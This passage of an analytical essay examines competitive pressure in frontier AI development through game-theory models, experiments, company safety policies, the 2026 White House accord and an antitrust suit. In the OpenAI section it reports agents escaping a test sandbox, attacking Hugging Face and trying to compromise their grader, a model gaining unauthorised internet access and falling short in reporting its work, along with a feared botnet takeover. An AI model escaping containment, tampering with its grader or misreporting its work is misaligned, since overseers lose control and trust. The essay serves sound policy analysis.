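At a 5 percent risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whether the other pauses (5 instead of 0) or builds (−4.5 instead of −14), yet both would do better if both paused than if both built. A treaty would need inspectors who could catch cheating and penalties large enough to deter it, because each side would gain by breaking the treaty in secret.

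At 20 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part and will otherwise settle for a rabbit. A side that expects the other to pause now prefers to pause too, since building alone would leave it 10 worse off. If it expects the other to build, it will also build, because −18 is better than −26. Both sides pausing and both sides building are therefore stable outcomes. Each side needs good evidence that the other has paused, but penalties aren't needed because neither wants to build alone.

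In the last column, pausing is better whatever the other side does. Nobody wants to win this race, and a government that understood the payoffs would stay out of it without a treaty. The main task would be convincing governments of the danger. The essay treats this game as a limiting case because, if only the winner's AI could cause a disaster, the game arises only when disaster is certain. But in a reply to a reader, the essay's author accepts that the game could arise much more widely if a loser's AI could also cause a disaster. With the payoffs above, it then replaces the stag hunt at a risk of only about 11 percent.

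The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad a disaster would be. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who held that a pause makes sense only if the risk is well above 50 percent. By the formula, a threshold of 50 percent would mean that winning is as good as extinction is bad.

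Some leaders may come close to believing that. One reader of the essay pointed out that an executive who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see the race as a choice between dying and living almost forever. A race can also start when only one side thinks the risk is low enough to build. If one government puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first will build in any case, and the second, which would otherwise have held back, will build too because it knows the first will.

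### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine the two approaches. Two states, one of which may be ahead, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. The greater the technological uncertainty, σ, the less being ahead affects who wins.

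Their formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival also pauses, and above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. The results below are for two equally capable states, with C measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Assumptions | Only a race is stable | A race or a joint pause is stable | Each pauses whatever the other does |
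|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A joint pause is therefore stable in all three rows if a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. A smaller prize or more doubt about whether extra speed would bring victory also helps to keep the pause stable.

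When one state is well ahead, the model has a fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time in an equal contest, then for C between about 1.0 and 3.7 the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader's caution can encourage the laggard to race because it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent, enough for the laggard to consider the danger worth accepting.

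The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it treats a pause as perfectly safe. One of the two states also still ends up with superintelligence, so the modelled pause resembles slow and careful development more than a ban. The team also argues that states increasingly fear loss of control, and cites open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and new government safety institutes. This is evidence about the public and researchers more than about the few people who would order a pause. President Trump, for example, refused Amodei's call for a slower pace. The team concedes that competition still dominates.

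### Why firms keep racing when they would rather nobody won

Leaving the race may not protect a company that fears advanced AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to be first but leaves less for preventing a disaster. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

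They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for each firm, but firms keep racing. Dziuda explained in an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to the disasters that others might cause.

Suppose three identical firms race for a prize worth 100, with a 60 percent chance of a disaster that costs each of them 100. Even the winner can expect only 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. A firm that withdraws while the others continue at the same risk can expect −60. If it stays, it has a one-third chance of winning and can expect about −47. All three would be better off if nobody raced, but each prefers to stay while the others do.

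The critical size also affects what governments should do about compute and money. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But in a market with few firms, it can still reduce the danger, because firms that value what they are building spend some of the extra resources on safety. In a crowded market, it increases the danger. A limit on compute could therefore make a small group of developers less safe, even while slowing them down.

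Others emphasise fear of coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the option to wait has value, but that competitors discount it too heavily because they see second place as a threat to their existence. Some company leaders say they would wait if they could. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were asked whether they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Hassabis answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer it, though he thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

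Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask what makes such a pause difficult. In their model, two firms advance continuously and can stop at any time, but cannot start again. The danger comes from whoever is at the frontier and ends only when both firms have stopped. A firm that stops keeps the profits from its existing technology, but its rival can reduce them by continuing to advance.

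If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race always ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival's technology would never improve again. Whoever stops first at that point knows that the other will notice and stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, each would like the other to stop first. When the delay is long enough, the firms may race forever, which in this model makes disaster certain.

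Trust matters as well as monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With an intermediate amount, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects. In this middle range, somewhat faster monitoring can do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. With still faster monitoring, stopping becomes stable again.

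This is compatible with the 2013 result that information is dangerous because the two models are about different information. In the older model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and therefore how much they must risk to win, while in the newer one, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. Someone designing an agreement might want to reveal a company's conduct while keeping its technical progress confidential, though inspectors may have trouble seeing one without the other.

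### How much speed the prize adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them, and laboratories that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

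The laboratories spend half their compute on capabilities when they race, and they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profit, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer a month's delay must make the industry before a laboratory accepts it. He measures danger as accumulated hazard, which totals about 1.39 over the whole period at full speed. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces this total by 0.0025, which makes up for the delayed profits. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it fears losing the prize and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The rest falls on its two rivals.

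The commercial prize matters a good deal, but how much depends on which change comes first. If the prize no longer rewarded speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement from a common rule. If laboratories first had to take full account of the danger they cause, removing the reward for speed would account for only 39 percent of that improvement, because the reward and the disregard for danger multiply each other's effects. The 75 percent figure is for three laboratories. With two, the chance is 53 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent.

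In this model, one careful laboratory can reduce the risk, but much less than a rule for everyone can. If one laboratory almost stops its capabilities research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop a little over a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves. In the UChicago Harris interview, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues sounded more hopeful that competitors would slow down if one laboratory credibly committed to caution. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize, and that if the prize is small, rivals may even speed up after a small act of restraint.

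Safety work also lowers the risk less when laboratories can change their speed. If every laboratory in the model raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they respond to the lower danger by moving faster, with 75 percent of compute going to capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary accord on safety audits that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race, since it does not cover speed.

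The precise figures deserve little weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half their compute for research and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model is not evidence that real laboratories race this hard. The common rule leaves 0.06 percent of compute for capabilities research, which is nearly a complete halt. The direction of the results is more robust. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 percent, the common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent, but the prize explains less than half of the difference on average.

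### What people do in an experimental race

All these models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game instead. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant represented a company and chose in every round between Safe, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

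Unsafe also paid more in the round itself. A player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe against a Safe opponent, who got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe they got 2 each, and if both chose Safe they got 1 each. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, split between players if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

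Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The gap between the 10 percent group and the others was real but fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found practically no difference. They had also predicted that people who took bigger gambles in a separate test would be more likely to choose Unsafe, but they were not.

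The higher maximum may have had so little effect partly because a player facing a Safe opponent over nine rounds needs to choose Unsafe only once to win all 100 points instead of half. Even in the highest-risk group, that one choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 45 percent chance to 65 percent. This is roughly what the stag hunt would suggest, since a player who expects the other to race has more reason to race too.

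The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first move. After a player had chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again, but this may be only because reckless players get ahead. The researchers devised all these analyses after seeing that their original predictions had failed.

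The experiment also does not show that competition itself causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. A setback harmed only the winner, whereas in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the danger falls on everyone, and much of the trouble comes from firms that ignore the harm they do to others. People might be more careful if their mistakes could ruin the other player, or they might take more risks because they would bear only part of the harm.

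In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven language models in the same race and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54 percent. GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) chose it less often, while three Gemini models chose it more often (73 to 83 percent). People differed widely in how they played, but most of the models kept to a few patterns.

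The researchers also ran races of three to five players with two of the models, and neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the instructions, so these races are not a clean test of the prediction that crowded races are more dangerous.

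Some models may not have understood the game well. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues told models to play as a bold executive instead of a cautious one, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points.

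## How far competition has taken choices away from the leading actors

The race models predict that competitors will take more risk than they would like. This is hard to check against events, because companies and governments rarely reveal how much risk they would have liked. A company that releases an AI model early may have felt it had no alternative, or may have wanted to do so all along.

Competition narrows an actor's choices when it makes the consequences of an option worse than the actor will accept, even though the option is still physically possible. For example, any AI company could stop training models tomorrow, but its rivals might then take its customers.

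Suppose a company might delay a model by three months for more tests. Without rivals, the delay would cost it $1 billion in late sales, and it would pay up to $3 billion for the extra safety, so it would delay. If rivals would also take $4 billion of its business in those months, the total cost is $5 billion and it releases the model now. In general, if V is what the option is worth to the actor, c is its cost without rivals and r is the extra cost that rivals add, competition has taken the option away when c ≤ V < c + r.

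If the company valued the extra tests at only $500 million, it would not have delayed even without rivals. It might still blame them in public, but that would be an excuse. A company can also blame its rivals sincerely but mistakenly, if it overestimates r.

V depends on the actor's values. A company that cares more about safety will give up more for it, so the same rivals may take a choice away from one company and leave it open to another. Outsiders cannot observe V directly, but they can watch what an actor does when competitive pressure changes.

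| What happens | Competition took the choice away | The actor never wanted it | Competition is an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals slow down, or the actor gets far ahead | It slows down | It carries on | It carries on and gives a new reason |
| Somebody proposes a rule that binds everyone | It supports the rule and accepts the cost | It opposes the rule | It supports the idea but opposes each actual rule |
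| A rival slows down and loses little | It reconsiders | It ignores the example | It explains why its own case is different |

These signs can mislead. A company may support a rule for everyone because it would hurt smaller rivals more, and one that would like to slow down may never get the chance to prove it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It tied safeguards to capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would need stricter protections. If Anthropic could not put those protections in place in time, it would pause training or delay the release. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

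Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

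In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises unconditionally to maintain protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its existing ones, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals for itself. Stronger measures, such as security against thieves working for a state, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever safeguards fall behind.

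Anthropic's main justification for dropping the promise closely resembles the race models. The company argues that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because of a disadvantage it expected to face.

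Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone, since the think tank RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

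Even a company with no rivals would face most of these problems. It would still struggle to measure the danger or keep out the best state hackers. Competition matters because the old policy required a company that could not meet the standard to stop, and a company loses much more by stopping when rivals are only weeks behind.

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes what it would do with "highly capable" models if the pressure eased. These models could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic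 will match them, delaying development if necessary. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay development.

These commitments fit the claim that competition, rather than indifference, led to the new policy. But the promise to wait while in the lead may never apply. The lead has sometimes passed from one company to another within weeks, and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence of a lead is clear enough.

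The policy also makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others would pose the danger anyway, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of other developers and describe what it has done to get governments to act. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and the trust that chooses some of its directors must approve the report.

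Critics objected to the broken promise as well as to the new rules. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it better to admit the change than to break the promise later, but feared that pointing to other companies would become a "basically universal excuse" to continue. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of Anthropic, who recalled its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, defended the changes as an attempt to find out which firm commitments have the most leverage when policy and coordination look less promising than the company had expected.

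Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. However, they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. On balance they prefer the new policy because it is more honest, but they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

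Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for regulation of all American frontier companies in September 2026. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces his post from the end of November, which announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. It's debatable whether six weeks is long enough to meet that standard, but the delay does show that the company could still choose to wait without the old rule.

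### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI has paused more often, and its pauses offer some evidence of what a company loses by holding back. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the program that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. A few weeks later OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

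OpenAI announced its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The tighter security caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covered.

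Altman called for common standards, but EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that he said OpenAI would continue its own safety work while supporting the wider effort. Not every competitor followed. PYMNTS's headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's acceleration.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving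 up too easily on difficult tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI remained among the leaders despite the interruptions. It had released GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than a month after announcing the first pause, and in November its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two leading models on Epoch AI's index. If companies expected any pause to ruin them, these events suggest they overestimated r, at least for short pauses by a company near the front.

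Safety may not have been the only motive. When Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was considering a voluntary pause with its rivals, the company was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a worse product, and customers may return to it less often. These motives make the pauses weaker evidence of OpenAI's character, but not of what a leading company is free to do.

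The delays so far have lasted weeks, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, so a company that stopped for a year on its own would fall far behind even the followers if they kept up their pace. No leading company has tried this. The evidence suggests that the leaders can still delay a training run or cancel a release, but that competition may have ruled out a long pause by one company alone.

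In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for cancelling the release but argued that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. It could have judged them differently if a rival had been about to release a better model, and outsiders might never have known.

### The call to slow down and the charge of self-interest

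In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed that companies slow down together. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that Amodei did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

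Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way, so researchers could learn little from them about preventing such behavior. Current models show this behavior, and researchers can study it.

Under the proposal, each frontier company would first give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

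Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support. However, agreeing in public is easy, and it did not commit any of them to a particular limit on speed.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a prisoner's dilemma, with neither wanting to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin adds that both companies were preparing to list their shares at valuations of more than $1 trillion, which gave them another reason not to slow down. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, while Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

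David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, denied that the companies were trapped. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he wrote that if they found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also pointed out that caution was in their own interest, because they could face enormous claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

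OpenAI's pauses support Sacks on short delays, but they do not show that one company's restraint is enough. In Gan's model, one laboratory that almost stops its capabilities research reduces the risk much less than a shared rule does. A company may not need permission to slow down, but it may still have good reason to want its rivals to do the same.

Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use regulation to keep out newer ones. Il Foglio explains how this could work. If Anthropic accepts outside evaluators voluntarily, it bears a cost that its rivals avoid. If the state then requires evaluators everywhere, the rule favors whichever company can bear the cost most easily. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The newspaper compares it to "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for cases in which people with moral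 reasons and people with financial ones support the same restriction. It argues that in this case the same person has both kinds of reasons.

The costs are large enough to make this plausible. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic can easily afford $200 million a year, but most start-ups could not. The article also questions the independence of METR, the non-profit testing organisation that Amodei suggested as an evaluator. Part of METR's money comes from a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

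These are good reasons to want evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay, but they don't show that the danger is invented. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an account of the July incident, and Anthropic has disclosed similar but less serious incidents of its own. Amodei's proposed regulation would apply to American frontier companies, so most start-ups would not face it unless they reached the frontier.

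Trump made almost the opposite accusation to Sacks's, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The effect on the leaders would depend heavily on what the rules covered. Audits have large fixed costs, which hurt newcomers most, whereas a limit on the speed of progress would hold back the leading companies. If Anthropic supported audits but resisted every workable speed limit, the accusation that it was protecting itself would become much stronger.

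### Washington, Beijing and the word "race"

The US government could order all the American companies to slow down, which would remove much of their fear of one another. Trump refused in September, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, though he told reporters that some guardrails were possible. Vice President JD Vance had earlier worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI whose goals did not perfectly match people's.

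These arguments imply different things about whether China has narrowed the government's choice. Hegseth acknowledged a danger but judged another to be worse, so he might have chosen differently if China had been no threat. Trump also called the danger a "hoax". If he believes that, he would see little benefit in slowing down even without China, and may never have wanted to.

The administration's other decisions also complicate the argument from China. For example, it was willing to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which is short of chips. Officials may have had reason to think the sales would help the United States in the long run, but a government that considered every month of its lead essential would probably have been more reluctant. The clearest evidence would be its response to a verifiable Chinese offer to slow down as well, but China has not made one.

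Chinese state media responded to Amodei's proposal with suspicion. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call on AI* (2026) pointed to Anthropic's support for tighter chip controls and its $40 million donation to a group that campaigns for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, *China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and called it an attempt to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI.

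The newspapers are right that the proposal would favour the United States. Amodei wanted a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, so China would have to accept second place, much as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan. That doesn't mean the safety concerns are a pretext. China's own standards authority has warned that AI may escape human control, and *China Daily* itself called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, starting with a planned dialogue on AI safety.

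Arbel and Tokson blame part of the problem on the word "race". Each government sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds by investing more, which the other takes as further proof. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can create one. They call the idea a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because of the actions it inspires.

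They also think the idea gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. Lobbyists cited the race with China when they asked Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Yet governments routinely regulate medicines, cars and chemicals while trying to lead the world in making them. Losing some ground to a competitor is normally one drawback to weigh against others, but the race metaphor makes it look like a reason not to regulate at all. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could be dangerous in itself, because it encourages developers to cut corners and makes cooperation harder.

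This criticism is strongest if the contest is a stag hunt, in which each government races only because it expects the other to. A president who says there will be no second place could strengthen that expectation. The race experiment gives this some support, since people were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had.

But the competition has causes besides the word. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, rent scarce compute from some of the same suppliers and hire from the same small group of researchers. They would be under pressure to move quickly even if no politician had mentioned China. Arbel and Tokson accept that normal competitive pressure would continue without the metaphor, but they expect companies would then take more time over testing and safeguards, if only to avoid lawsuits. Better language might therefore reduce the competitive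 disadvantage of caution without removing it.

### An accord without penalties

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

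IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* summarises the four layers of protection described in the one-page text. First, each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that faults are fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

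Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and no court can enforce it. The signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but had not named its members or explained how it would work.

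If every signatory pays for audits, none of them loses business to the others by doing so. But a company that quietly weakened its controls would still save money, and its rivals might not find out, because the auditors report to its own board. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can safely stop racing only if each can soon see that the other has stopped. The accord does little to provide that information, and it sets no limit on speed, so the signatories haven't promised a slowdown that anyone could verify.

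Trump did not present the accord as a slowdown either. At the signing he again described a contest with China, which he said would have a winner, a loser and "probably" no second place. But the same government that rejected a slower pace still asked companies for audits, so the fear of China had ruled out some safety measures but not all of them.

### The legal risk of slowing down together

Competitors who want to slow down together also face American antitrust law, which generally forbids them to agree to restrict what they produce. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, asking to represent others across the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies made an unlawful agreement, largely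 on the day of the essay, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs have to show there was an agreement. Four executives who each decide to slow down have not necessarily made one, even if they praise the same essay in public. But the proposal called for coordination, and the replies came within a day. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

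Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reported that Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but thought OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before starting work. The two may have had different kinds of action in mind. OpenAI can admit evaluators or cancel a model by itself, but setting how fast both companies improve their models would take an agreement with Anthropic.

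Existing law offers at best partial protection to AI companies that agree to slow development. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, but it does not fully cover an agreement to slow down. The firm advises companies to involve the government and perhaps seek new legislation. It adds that they would have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

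Antitrust law thus adds an obstacle to slowing down, separate from the pressure of competition. Each company may be willing to slow down if the others do, but their lawyers may advise them against making the agreement that would let them do it. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. When they sued, however, the president was dismissing calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy".

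## Whether the path set by early-placed actors is the most probable one

The leading AI companies can still delay a model by a few weeks, but none has tried to stop for a year while its rivals carry on. Step 4 of the argument is a forecast that the most probable path for the transition as a whole is the one these companies and their governments set.

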